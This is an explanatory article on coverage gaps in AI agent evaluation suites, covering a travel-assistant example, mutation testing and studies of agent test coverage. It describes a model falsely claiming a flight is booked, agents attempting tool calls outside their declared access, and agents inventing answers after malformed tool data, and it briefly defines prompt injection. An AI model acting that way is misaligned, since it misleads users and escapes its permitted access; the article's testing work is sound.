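# Untested pathways in AI evaluation suites: tool use, fallbacks, alternate inputs and rare conditions

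## What is an untested pathway in an AI evaluation suite?

An evaluation suite is a set of test cases, with a means of running and scoring them, that developers use to judge an AI model or system. Each test case gives the system an input and states what counts as success. A pathway is one route through the system's behaviour, defined by how the input arrived, which tools the system used, which model answered and what conditions the system met on the way. A pathway is untested when users can take it but the suite does not provide adequate evidence of what happens when they do. Many current systems can search, make payments, send messages, switch between models and accept speech or images. Each ability adds pathways that a suite can miss even when the system passes every test.

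### A travel assistant and its parts

Imagine an online travel agency with an assistant that finds and books flights. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that takes text (its context) and continues it. The model alone cannot look up a fare or charge a card, so the agency connects it to a harness, the ordinary software that parses the model's output, runs its tools, keeps its context and handles errors. The model and harness together are called an agent.

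*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) is stricter and requires four elements: a loop that alternates between the model's output and the outside world's response, an interface to tools, active management of what enters the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys instructions. Testers also use the term "evaluation harness" for the part of the suite that feeds test cases to a system and scores the results. "Harness" without an adjective means the software around the model.

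A tool call is a model's structured request for the harness to run a function. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as a tool name plus a set of arguments. The travel assistant's model might write `search_flights(from="Leeds", to="Lisbon", date="2026-11-20")`, but the search doesn't run until the harness reads that text and runs the function.

The assistant has two tools, `search_flights` and `charge_card`. It has a main model and a backup model from a different company. Customers can type to it or call it by phone, and speech-recognition software turns what callers say into text.

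### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an AI system to book the cheapest flight from Leeds to Lisbon on Friday 20 November, as long as it's under £150. The path the system takes to handle this request can branch at every step.

1. The request arrives. If the customer types, the harness receives the exact words. If the customer speaks, it receives a transcript, in which £150 may have become £115.
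2. The harness builds the context from the agency's instructions, the conversation so far and the descriptions of the two tools. A very long conversation no longer fits, so the harness shortens it, and a detail from early on (a child is travelling too) can drop out.
3. The harness sends the context to the main model. If the model's provider is overloaded or returns an error, the harness tries again or sends the same context to the backup model.
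4. The model responds. It may call `search_flights`, ask whether the customer has luggage, or state a fare without searching at all.
5. The harness parses the call and runs the search. A malformed date sends it into error-handling code. A well-formed call can return a list of flights, an empty list, an error, or yesterday's fares. The harness adds whatever came back to the context, and the loop returns to step 2.
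6. With a fare of £89 in its context, the model calls `charge_card`. The payment can go through, the bank can decline it, or the fare can have risen to £160 since the search. The model then writes its final message and the loop ends.

The loop is typical. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness with much the same loop. The harness builds the context, calls the model, sends the model's output to a tool or to the user, collects the tool's result, and checks whether the context has grown too long.

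Even a rough count gives many routes for one sentence of English. With two channels, two models and five possible outcomes, there are 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 routes, before allowing for a change of model between the search and the payment. The five outcomes are that the search fails, the search finds nothing, the search finds flights but the model attempts no payment, the bank declines the payment, and the payment succeeds.

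### Four kinds of pathway

Some pathways run through tool calls. These pathways differ by tool and by result, so a successful payment and a declined one are separate pathways even though the same function handles both.

Other pathways run through a fallback, which is what a system does when its normal route is unavailable or blocked. The travel assistant might retry, pass the request to the backup model, or hand the customer to a human. Ready-made software can handle much of this. LiteLLM routes requests among models, and its documentation, *Fallback management*, describes fallbacks for a model that is unavailable, over its rate limit or returning errors. With AssemblyAI's *Model Fallbacks* feature, the developer names one or more backup models, and the company's gateway tries them automatically if the first one fails. A developer can therefore add a second model with very little new code,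 so there is little to prompt anyone to write new tests.

An input channel is the way content reaches the model: typed text, speech, an image, a file, a tool result or a programming interface. Tool results are easy to overlook, but if `search_flights` returns a paragraph of an airline's baggage rules, that paragraph enters the model's context just as the customer's words do.

A pathway may also depend on a trigger condition, a circumstance that must hold before a given behaviour appears. Some trigger conditions are written in the harness's code, such as a rule that payments above £500 need a second confirmation. Others exist only in what the model has learned. For example, an agency's model might book the wrong day whenever a customer writes a date as 03/04. That condition isn't written in the code, so the agency may find out about it from a complaint.

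These kinds overlap. When a customer phones during an outage and the bank declines their card, a single conversation involves an alternate channel, a fallback and an unusual tool result.

### Full marks on half the system

Suppose the agency writes forty test cases. Thirty ask about fares and ten ask for a booking. The suite sends each one as typed text while the main model is working. The developers have disconnected `charge_card` because every call would spend real money. For the booking cases, the grader (the code that scores a run) looks for the word "booked" in the final message. The model searches, finds no way to pay, and writes "Your flight is booked" anyway, so the grader passes the booking cases and the assistant scores forty out of forty overall.

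Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent to explain the difference between a transcript and an outcome, which this grader fails to distinguish. The transcript records what the agent wrote and did, and it may end with a claim that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A perfect grader would still leave most routes untouched, and to see that, the developers need a different measure. Coverage is the share of a stated list of items that the tests exercised at least once. Each item on the list is an obligation, and the recorded evidence from a run that the tests exercised it is a witness. So

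coverage = (obligations with at least one witness) ÷ (all obligations on the list).

For the travel assistant a short list might look like this.

| Obligation | Witness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls `search_flights` | Yes | Every test case needs a fare |
| The assistant calls `charge_card` | No | The developers disconnected it |
| The main model answers | Yes | It was working throughout |
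| The backup model answers | No | Nothing made the main model fail |
| A request arrives as text | Yes | The suite sends text |
| A request arrives as speech | No | The suite bypasses the telephone line |

Coverage is 3 out of 6, or 50%, while the pass rate is 100%. The pass rate is a fraction of the tests the developers wrote, whereas coverage is a fraction of the items on a list of what the system contains. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) makes the same point about multi-agent systems, which can complete a task successfully even if some of their tools never run.

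Coverage depends heavily on what the developers list. If they list every combination of tool, model and channel, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 obligations, and the same forty tests cover one of them (search, main model, text). Coverage falls to 12.5%, although the assistant and its tests have not changed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that even full coverage under their own criteria does not guarantee correct, safe or good output.

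### Line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score

The idea of coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where the list of obligations can come straight from the code. These three lines might sit inside the travel assistant's harness, at the end of a function that picks the cheapest fare from a list sorted by price:

```python
if flights:
    fare = flights[0].price
return fare
```

The first line checks that the list of flights isn't empty. The second takes the price of the first flight, and the third returns that price.

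Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. A single test with two flights, at £89 and £140, runs all three lines, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that the tests produce. The `if` has two outcomes, and the test produced only one, so branch coverage is 50%. The bug is in the other outcome. When the search finds no flights, the program skips the second line, and the function crashes on the third because the fare has no value. *Branch coverage measurement*, a page in the manual for the Python coverage tool coverage.py, explains the measure using a function with the same structure.

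Neither figure depends on whether the test examines the answer. Mutation score does. It is the share of deliberately inserted code faults that make at least one test fail. Each altered copy of the program is a mutant, and a test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the altered copy. Take three mutants of the function above:

- One reverses the condition, to `if not flights`.
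- One takes the last flight instead of the first.
- One replaces the condition with `True`, so that the second line always runs.

Suppose the test checks only that the function returns a number. It kills the first mutant, which crashes on a list with flights in it. The second mutant survives because it returns £140, which is a number. The third also survives because it behaves exactly like the original on this input. The mutation score is 1 out of 3. If the developers tighten the test to require £89, it also kills the second mutant, which takes the last flight, and the score rises to 2 out of 3. The third, the `True` mutant, still survives because no test supplies an empty list.

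These measures apply to a harness as to any other program, and audits that have used them on real agents find large gaps. Agent benchmarks rarely reveal such gaps. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) observes that these benchmarks mostly score success on whole tasks and treat the agent as a black box.

### What a language model changes

In conventional testing, a test that reaches a line of code today will usually reach it tomorrow, but this is less certain with a language model. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus,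 2026) explains that runs can still differ, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can change which of several close candidates is picked. One different token then changes the context for everything after it. For example, a booking request might lead to a call to `charge_card` in one run, while in the next the model asks a question about luggage and the test case ends without calling `charge_card`.

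Coverage of an agent therefore describes a particular set of runs, and rerunning the same test cases can change it. Two runs can also call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. Yagubyan measures this difference separately from the choice of tools. A coverage list that names only the tools does not distinguish a charge of £89 from one of £890.

The other difficulty is listing the pathways. A program can list both outcomes of the `if` in the three lines above, and developers can list the assistant's tools, models and channels because somebody had to configure them. But nobody can list all the ways of asking for a flight, or all the trigger conditions that training has left in a model. The harness has the same problem, because part of its code has to handle whatever the model writes. Xiong and colleagues describe the inputs that such code needs as often implicit, dynamic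 and "difficult to enumerate". Measuring line coverage on the model does not help, because the software that runs a neural network executes largely the same lines for every input. A single request therefore brings coverage close to its maximum and gives almost no information about the next request.

### Three meanings of "untested"

When the agency's developers say that payment is untested, they may mean that no run has ever reached it, as in the table above. A coverage list shows this gap directly. The developers can fix it by adding a test case that leads the model to call `charge_card`, with a simulated payment service so that no money moves.

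Suppose they build that. The model now calls `charge_card`, the harness records a witness, and coverage on the short list rises from 3 to 4 out of 6. But the call was for £890 instead of £89, and the grader still looks only for the word "booked", so the tests reach payment without checking it. Tests of conventional software can have the same problem. *Assertion Free Testing* (2004) retells, at third hand, a story about a contractor whose tests contained no assertions, the statements that say what a result should be. Such tests can run every line of a program and still detect very little. Mutation testing distinguishes this problem from code that tests never reach. In *Mutant states and metrics*, a page in the manual for the mutation-testing tool Stryker, a mutant that no test reaches has the status "no coverage", and a mutant that tests reach without failing has the status "survived". Both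 lower the mutation score, but only a surviving mutant indicates a weak check.

The developers then make the grader compare the amount charged with the fare. They run the test once and it passes. Payment may still be untested in the sense that the tests have reached it too few times to judge. If the assistant charges the wrong amount on 5% of runs, a single run will miss the error 95% of the time, and ten independent runs will all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Small samples can miss large failure rates too. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. A coverage list marks the payment tool as covered after the first run that uses it, so the coverage figure is the same after one run as after a thousand.

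## How much of an agent's own code do developers' tests reach?

Xiong and colleagues ran the developers' tests for ten widely used open-source agents and measured line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score. On average, the tests reached less than half of the code that handles what the model writes.

Developers write these software tests to check that the harness works, and usually run them with a prepared answer in place of a live model. The results give no direct information about the private evaluations that AI laboratories run on their models, which serve a different purpose. The results still matter to anyone who uses an agent, because every request passes through the harness whichever model answers it.

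### Tracing code from the model's output

Much of a harness's code has little to do with what the model writes. It reads settings, connects to the model's provider and prepares the environment in which tools run. Xiong and colleagues wanted to separate this code from the code whose behaviour depends on the model's output, which they call LLM-dependent harness code (model-dependent code, for short). They cite *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports, as evidence that many agent failures occur where the model and the harness interact.

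A statement counts as model-dependent if it depends on the model's output, either directly or through other statements. A few lines from the travel assistant's harness show how this works:

```python
settings = load_settings()
reply = call_model(context)
call = reply.tool_call
if call is not None:
    result = run_tool(call.name, call.arguments)
    log("A tool has run")
```

The tracing starts at `call_model` on the second line. The third line copies part of the reply, so it has a data dependency on the model's output. The `if` and the `run_tool` line use that copy, so they have one too. The last line runs only when the model has called a tool, so it has a control dependency, though it doesn't use the model's output. The first line has neither kind of dependency, so it isn't on the list.

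In a real project, the researchers' analysis tool finds the statements that call a model, whether through OpenAI's own software or a library such as LiteLLM. It marks the returned value and follows it through assignments, object fields, and function arguments and results, repeating until a pass through the program marks nothing new. General program-analysis tools can also follow values, but they don't recognise which calls return a model's output or how agents package that output into messages and tool calls. The researchers' tool follows these explicit dependencies, so it may miss model output that leaves the program and comes back, for example through a file.

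On average, 22% of a project's lines and 32% of its branches were model-dependent. In all ten agents, the model-dependent share of branches was between 1.10 and 1.75 times the share of lines, probably because this code checks many conditions, such as whether a reply contains a tool call and whether the tool exists.

### From 5% to 93%

The study included only projects with at least 10,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), an official release in the previous 18 months and a test suite that the researchers could run. The last condition excludes projects with no working tests, so the results are probably better than they would be for agents in general. The table gives the number of tests in each project and the results for its model-dependent code.

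| Agent | Purpose | Tests | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Interactive coding | 595 | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | Interactive coding | 549 | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | General purpose | 2,352 | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 2,646 | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| Aider | Interactive coding | 489 | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
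| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 90 | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| Browser Use | Browser automation | 869 | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| PR-Agent | Code review | 478 | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
| GPT Researcher | Research synthesis | 47 | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 75 | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| **Average** | | | **44.27%** | **41.18%** | **33.60%** |

The average gives each project equal weight, and Kimi Code pulls it up. Without Kimi Code, average line coverage falls to about 39%.

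The number of tests is a poor guide to how much of an agent's code they reach. OpenHands and Kimi Code are similar in size, at about 195,000 and 166,000 lines of code. OpenHands has more than four times as many tests, but they reach 55% of its model-dependent lines, while Kimi Code's tests reach 93%. SWE-agent's 90 tests reach 45%, although it is the smallest of the ten agents.

Comparisons between programming languages need care. The three agents with the highest line coverage and mutation scores are also the three that the researchers class as TypeScript projects, and they measured those with different tools from the seven Python projects. Mutation tools differ in the faults they insert, so the gap between OpenClaw's mutation score of 53% and OpenHands's 42% may partly reflect the tools.

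It is unclear whether developers test model-dependent code less than the rest of their projects. Line coverage is lower for model-dependent code (44%, against 49% for whole projects), and this is true in eight of the ten agents. Its branch coverage is higher on average, at 41% against 37%. Xiong and colleagues argue that such important code should get more attention than the rest, but the figures show that it usually doesn't get much more.

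The mutation score of 33.60% means that the tests missed about two-thirds of the faults that the researchers inserted. Of all the inserted faults, about 38% were in code that no test ran, and another 26% or so were in code that tests ran without failing. Even in code that they ran, the tests caught only roughly 56% of the faults (33.60 out of 59.52). Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted faults may not fully represent the bugs that occur in practice.

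Tests without assertions may account for some of the surviving faults. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that 10.6% of the test methods added in code changes that people made alone had no assertions, compared with 6.4% in changes made with a coding agent's help. If the ten agents' developers write similar tests, missing assertions probably explain only some of the surviving faults, and many got past assertions that were too loose.

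### Why Kimi Code's tests reach further

All ten projects rely heavily on mocks, which return prepared answers in place of a model or an outside service. Mocks make the model's part in a test repeatable, which is why *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) uses mocking as one of its three main techniques, along with recording a trace of each run and checking that trace automatically. Xiong and colleagues note that the heavy use of mocks matches the findings of *Tangent* (Pan, Stennett and colleagues, 2026), an empirical study of how developers test applications built on language models. They place *Tangent* among several studies that mainly describe patterns of testing, such as whether a test examines one small unit or the whole system, whereas their own study measures how much of the code the tests reach.

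A test that uses mocks still may not get far into the harness. Suppose the travel agency's developers want to test what happens when a fare rises between the search and the payment. The mock model must first request a search in a format the harness can parse. The mock search service must return a fare and attach it to the right request. The mock model must then call `charge_card`, and the mock payment service must report the new price in the form the harness expects. A mistake at any step sends the test into other code or stops it before it gets to the price change.

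Xiong and colleagues call these requirements agent-harness contracts. A contract specifies how the model's proposed actions map to tools, how results match the calls that produced them, and how later decisions depend on what has already happened.

Kimi Code's developers have built reusable helpers that satisfy many of these contracts. Some create mock replies with all the required fields, such as a reply that ends a turn or one that calls a tool. Fake models and scripted generators produce valid sequences of messages, and small local servers imitate the connection to a model provider. To test another branch, a developer can start from a working conversation and change the part relevant to that branch.

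OpenClaw's tests also contain many mocks, but its developers have organised them more ad hoc. To test a decision deep in the harness, a developer may have to work out the necessary messages, callbacks and stored state from scratch, then repeat much of that work for each variation. One mock reply is enough to test the normal route through a parser, but testing the error-handling routes takes many replies, each unusual in one respect and valid in the others.

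This explanation is plausible, but it comes from inspecting two projects that also differ in other ways. OpenClaw has about five times as much code as Kimi Code and coordinates several agents, while Kimi Code has one. Some experimental support comes from HarnessTester, the researchers' own test generator, which reached more code when it had help with the contracts.

### Which decisions the tests miss

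Total coverage doesn't show which kinds of code the tests leave out, so Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 model-dependent decision points from the ten agents. Each is a condition in the code with at least two possible outcomes, such as the `if` in the example above. Two annotators independently labelled each by the job it does, the kind of test it applies and the kind of value it examines. They agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A third reviewer helped settle the remaining disagreements.

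The projects' tests produced every outcome for 25.57% of the decision points, produced only some of the outcomes for another 24.57%, and never reached the remaining 49.86%.

Coverage varied a good deal with the job that the code does:

| Job of the decision point | Number in sample | Fully covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tool actions | 165 | 63 | 38.18% |
| Handling tool results and other feedback | 87 | 16 | 18.39% |
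| Recovering from errors | 51 | 9 | 17.65% |
| Orchestration | 98 | 14 | 14.29% |

Orchestration code controls the workflow, such as which step or agent comes next. Tests missed 63% of its decision points entirely, a higher share than for any other job. The remaining 299 decision points in the sample are in code that standardizes providers' replies or manages the model's context and memory. The totals imply that tests fully covered about 26% of them.

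Tool handling is therefore the best-covered job in the table, and error recovery is among the worst. These percentages are uncertain because the counts are small. If the 700 were a simple random sample of all such code, the 95% intervals would be about 31% to 46% for tool actions and about 10% to 30% for error recovery. The gap between those two looks real, although the true uncertainty is wider than these intervals suggest because the sample covers only ten projects. The order of the bottom three could easily change with another sample.

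Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool actions are easier to test because each tool has a schema, a formal list of the arguments it accepts. A developer can read the schema for `charge_card` and write tests with a valid amount, a negative amount and no amount. Recovery code has no such list, so to test what happens when a payment fails after a successful search, a developer has to recreate the conversation up to that point and then make the payment fail.

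The other labels fit this explanation. Tests fully covered 43.42% of the decision points that examine the contents of a tool call, but only 17.71% of those that examine text or other content the model generated. They did best on policy guards, which decide whether the harness may carry out an action, fully covering 15 of 30. A test can replace the policy with a mock that allows the action, then run again with one that blocks it. Nearly half of all decision points only check whether something is present or has the right structure, and tests fully covered just 22.12% of these. The value being checked has often passed through several earlier functions, so it may not be obvious what the mock model should output to change it.

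*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference for predictable code. More than 70% of testing effort went to deterministic components, which behave the same way each time. The part of the agent that uses a model to plan received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. These figures are shares of testing effort, so they don't measure how much of each component the tests reached.

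Test frameworks may contribute to the imbalance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that general frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in way to check an agent's sequence of steps, its delegation to other agents or its side effects on the outside world. Developers can write such checks themselves, but checking a single function's output takes much less work.

Tests also don't seem to concentrate where developers report the most trouble. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, sorted the problems that developers described in 8,710 GitHub discussions. Tool problems made up 14%, while problems with deciding when a task should end, including endless loops, made up 25.6%. That decision belongs to orchestration or something close to it. The two studies looked at different projects, and a discussion thread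 is not a confirmed bug. Even so, well-tested tools are not evidence that the loop around them works.

### What 157 projects test for

Ten popular agents are a small sample, and a coverage figure doesn't show whether anyone has tested for a particular danger. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) recorded which kinds of tests and safeguards each of 157 open-source agent projects contained.

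The researchers searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "browser agent" and added projects from curated lists. Each project had to have at least 100 stars as of May 2026, work with a language model and give the model some way to act, such as running commands or editing files. Reviewers then read the documentation, code, configuration and tests. They used automated searches and model-written summaries to find possible evidence, which they checked by hand, and had to support every label with something specific in the project's files.

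Conventional software tests were common, appearing in 137 projects (87.3%). The figures for tests aimed at agents' particular problems were lower:

- Security or safety tests appeared in 95 projects (60.5%). Many of these are boundary tests, which check that an agent can't go where it shouldn't. For example, Browser Use has tests to confirm that the agent can't open prohibited websites.
- Evaluations, benchmarks and similar exercises appeared in 78 projects (49.7%). These can test behaviour over several steps, such as whether Google's Gemini CLI chooses the expected sequence of tools.
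- Tests for prompt injection and other adversarial attacks appeared in only 8 projects (5.1%). In a prompt injection, text from a web page, file or tool result contains instructions that try to redirect the agent.

Dai and colleagues conclude that tests rarely target boundary, adversarial or multi-step tool failures. Their counts support this most clearly for adversarial tests. But about three-fifths of the projects have at least some security or safety tests and half have some form of evaluation, so "rarely" is too strong for those categories if it refers to the number of projects. It may well be right about the number of tests, but the study doesn't measure that, because it counts a project with one boundary test the same as a project with hundreds.

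The researchers also calculated how often a type of test was missing from the projects that particularly needed it. Security and safety tests were missing from 39.7% of such projects, evaluations from 52.4% and adversarial tests from 97.8%. The last figure matches 44 of the 45 projects in which reviewers saw a possible route from untrusted content to an action by the agent. These percentages have different denominators from the ones in the list, so subtracting them from 100 doesn't give the list's figures.

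The study did less to prevent inconsistent labelling than was done for the sample of 700 decision points. The reviewers developed their categories as they went along, settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often they agreed. They also did not test whether any of the projects' safeguards worked. Some projects may also have private tests or server-side protections that do not appear in the public code.

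Browser Use, which appears in both studies, shows why both kinds of evidence are useful. Dai and colleagues found tests for its website blocking, its removal of password fields from page snapshots and its filtering of sensitive values, so it counts as a project with security tests. In the version Xiong and colleagues measured, the whole test suite reached only 28.30% of the model-dependent lines.

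Tests can also miss some of the routes to the same action. In 152 of the 157 projects, Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes to similar powers, such as a command line, a programming interface and a plugin that can all change files. In 123 projects, they saw a possible way for an action that needs a check in one mode to be available through another. They describe these as situations for developers to review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. An agent might ask for permission before running a command in a chat window but not when a scheduled job starts the same command, and a test of the chat window alone would miss this.

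## How is coverage of tool use measured, and what does the number show?

A test with a mock model can show that a harness can run a tool, but not whether a live model will choose it. In May 2026, Kahani and Bagherzadeh published a method for measuring this in multi-agent workflows, in which several agents share the work and pass conversations to one another. They list the agents, tools and routes that the developers declared, run tests with a live model, and count how many of these the tests exercised.

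The coverage figure is a good guide to what a suite has left out. It is much less clear that a suite with higher coverage catches more faults, and there is hardly any direct evidence either way for agents' tool use.

### A graph of agents and tools

Kahani and Bagherzadeh represent a workflow as a graph whose points are agents and tools, joined by links. An allowed link joins an agent to a tool it may call, a restricted link joins an agent to a tool it must not call, and a handoff link joins an agent to another agent that can take over the conversation. Their software reads the graph from the developers' code and leaves out any agent that no chain of handoffs can reach.

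Each of their four criteria has its own list of obligations:

- Agent coverage is the share of reachable agents that took part in at least one test.
- Allowed-tool coverage is the share of allowed links that a test exercised, meaning that this particular agent called this particular tool.
- Restricted-tool coverage is the share of restricted links for which a test produced explicit evidence about the forbidden call.
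- Handoff coverage is the share of handoff links along which one agent passed the conversation to another.

All four use the usual coverage formula, which is the number of obligations with at least one witness divided by the total number on the list. One witness is enough, even if many other tests failed to produce one. When a list is empty, Kahani and Bagherzadeh set coverage to 1, so a workflow with no declared restrictions scores 100% for restricted-tool coverage without any tests.

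Each obligation is a link between an agent and a tool, so a tool that three agents may use appears on the list three times. This is stricter than listing each tool once. If a booking agent and a complaints agent can both charge a customer's card, a test of the booking agent covers only one of the two links.

### When a forbidden call never happens

For agents, allowed tools and handoffs, the evidence of coverage, called a witness, is a record that something happened. Restrictions are harder to test because they are meant to prevent a call.

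Suppose the travel agency adds an agent that answers questions about baggage and must not call `charge_card`. In fifty tests, customers ask about suitcase sizes and the agent never charges anyone, but it had no reason to in any of them. If the absence of a call counted as coverage, a single test in which the customer says hello would cover every restriction in the system.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore require explicit evidence that a test challenged the restriction. For example, the customer might ask the baggage agent to pay for an extra suitcase right away. The record could then show the agent refusing, the harness blocking the call, or the agent trying to charge the card. Each of these counts as a witness, even the attempted charge, because coverage measures whether a test challenged the restriction and doesn't measure whether the restriction held.

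### Thirteen obligations for an airline

The main example is an airline's customer-service workflow, which comes with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A triage agent receives each request and has no tools. It can hand the customer to an FAQ agent, which may call `faq_lookup_tool`, or to a seat-booking agent, which may call `update_seat`. Both of these agents can hand the customer back to the triage agent.

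Suppose the airline has two tests. In one, a customer asks a question and the FAQ agent looks up the answer. In the other, a customer asks for a different seat and the seat-booking agent changes it. Both tests pass, and neither includes a handoff back to triage.

| Criterion | Obligations | Witnessed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| Allowed tools used | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
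| Restricted tools probed | 4 | 0 | Triage calling either tool; each specialist calling the other's tool |
| Handoffs made | 4 | 2 | Each specialist returning the customer to triage |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** | |

Total coverage is 7 out of 13, or 54%, with a pass rate of 100%. The table's list of missing items is more useful than the percentage because it shows developers which tests to write. For example, a customer who changes seats and then asks about baggage may need the handoff back to triage, which neither test covers.

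The percentage also depends on how much weight the restrictions get. Without them, the same two tests cover 7 of 9 obligations, or 78%.

### Getting a live model to take a chosen route

To cover a link, a test needs a message that gets the model to follow it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh generate these messages with DSPy, a library for building programs from calls to language models. A model writes a customer's message aimed at one obligation, without naming the tool or agent. The software then runs the workflow and checks for the witness. If the witness is missing, the software gives the writing model a record of the run and prompts it for another message, up to a total of five attempts.

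In one example, a workflow's main assistant is supposed to hand over customers who prefer Spanish. The first three messages asked for help in Spanish in different ways, and one asked for a transfer if the customer's Spanish wasn't good enough. The assistant answered all three itself, once in English. The fourth message asked it to reply in Spanish or connect the customer with someone who could, and the assistant then handed the customer over.

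The link now counts as covered, even though the assistant kept the conversation in three of the four runs instead of handing it over. Those three runs may matter more to the developers than the successful one, because they suggest that the rule for handing over Spanish speakers is unreliable. The formula leaves them out, so developers need to keep records of the failed runs as well as the final figure.

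### Results from ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried the method on ten workflows from OpenAI's examples and public projects built with the same toolkit. Together, the workflows have 49 reachable agents and 403 obligations.

| Workflow | Allowed tool links used | Handoffs made | Restricted calls elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Message filter | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
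| Social media | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Deep research clone | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Deep research (ydmitry) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Research bot | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Value investment | 13 of 24 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 12 |
| Autopitch | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 36 |
| Financial research | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 42 |
| Octagon venture capital | 11 of 12 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 132 |
| **Total** | **45 of 65 (69%)** | **31 of 41 (76%)** | **23 of 248 (9%)** |

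The paper's abstract gives different totals from the table, with 54 of 75 for allowed tools and 36 of 48 for handoffs. The table's figures are probably right, because its rows add up to them and because 49 + 65 + 248 + 41 = 403, which matches the abstract's overall total. With 75 and 48, the total would be 420.

Distance from the starting agent explains many of the gaps. In the four workflows where every allowed tool was at most one handoff away, the tests used all seven allowed links. Tools two handoffs away were harder to reach, as were tools belonging to agents with overlapping jobs.

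Other gaps come from the list itself. The value-investment workflow accounts for 11 of the 20 unused tool links. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that many of these were handoffs that their extraction software had listed as tools. Their test software couldn't call handoffs as ordinary functions, so better messages wouldn't have covered them. Without that workflow, allowed-tool coverage rises from 69% to 78%. A low figure can therefore mean that the tests are too limited or that the list contains items the tests can't call, and someone has to check the missing items to find out which.

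The results come from a single run of each evaluation, and another run could easily cover a different set of links. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, both wrote the messages and played the agents, and a stronger model might do better at either task. The tools were stand-ins that recorded each call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh present the results as evidence that the method is feasible and don't claim that the rates apply to other systems.

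The whole evaluation took about 11 hours and 3,637 calls to the model that wrote the messages, which is modest for workflows of this size. The Octagon workflow, with 12 agents and 12 tools, took nearly half of that time.

### What the 23 restricted calls mean

The 9% in the last column is the share of links for which the test messages led to an attempt at the forbidden call, so lower is better. Under the formal definition of restricted-tool coverage, a recorded refusal is a witness, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only attempted calls in this experiment. For the other 225 links, the messages didn't elicit the call within five tries. The results don't show how many of those tests produced an explicit refusal, so restricted-tool coverage as formally defined remains unknown.

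In most of the elicited calls, one agent was doing another's job. For example, when asked for recent viral posts, the social-media agent tried to search the web, which was outside its declared access. This mistake may do little harm with a web search, but it could be serious with a payment tool.

Developers also probably didn't write 248 separate prohibitions. In all ten workflows, the total number of allowed and restricted links equals the number of agents times the number of tools. Octagon, for example, has 12 agents and 12 tools, which make 144 pairs, of which 12 are allowed and 132 restricted. This suggests that the extraction software treated every pair that wasn't allowed as forbidden. The test software then supplied stand-ins for the forbidden tools so that it could record attempts to call them. In the original programs, some agents may have had no way to call the forbidden tools.

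The count of 23 may also be too low. Customer service scored 0 of 4, but during the test aimed at the seat-booking agent, the triage agent tried to call `faq_lookup_tool`, which is one of the four forbidden links. Kahani and Bagherzadeh list this call as "off-target" and use it to show that their recording works. Their own coverage formula counts a witness from any test, so the score should be 1 of 4.

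### A broken tool and an invented answer

The same tests can check what happens when a tool breaks. Kahani and Bagherzadeh reran the two allowed-tool tests for customer service with a tool that returned an internal error, then with one that returned malformed data. A run passed if the agent tried the tool, the program didn't crash, and the customer received a substantial reply that didn't include the raw error message.

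Both tests passed under both faults. After the internal error, the agents told the customer about a technical problem. But after the malformed data, they sometimes made up plausible content. Those runs still passed because the test didn't check whether the reply was true. An airline's agent could therefore give a customer an invented seat number even though the tool is covered and its fault test passes.

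### Can one score summarise coverage?

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a broader measure. AgentAssay is a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change, and it measures coverage in five dimensions:

| Dimension | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called at least once ÷ tools available |
| Decision path | Distinct sequences of actions and tools observed ÷ estimated number of possible sequences |
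| State space | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct simplified states observed and λ is the number expected for this type of agent |
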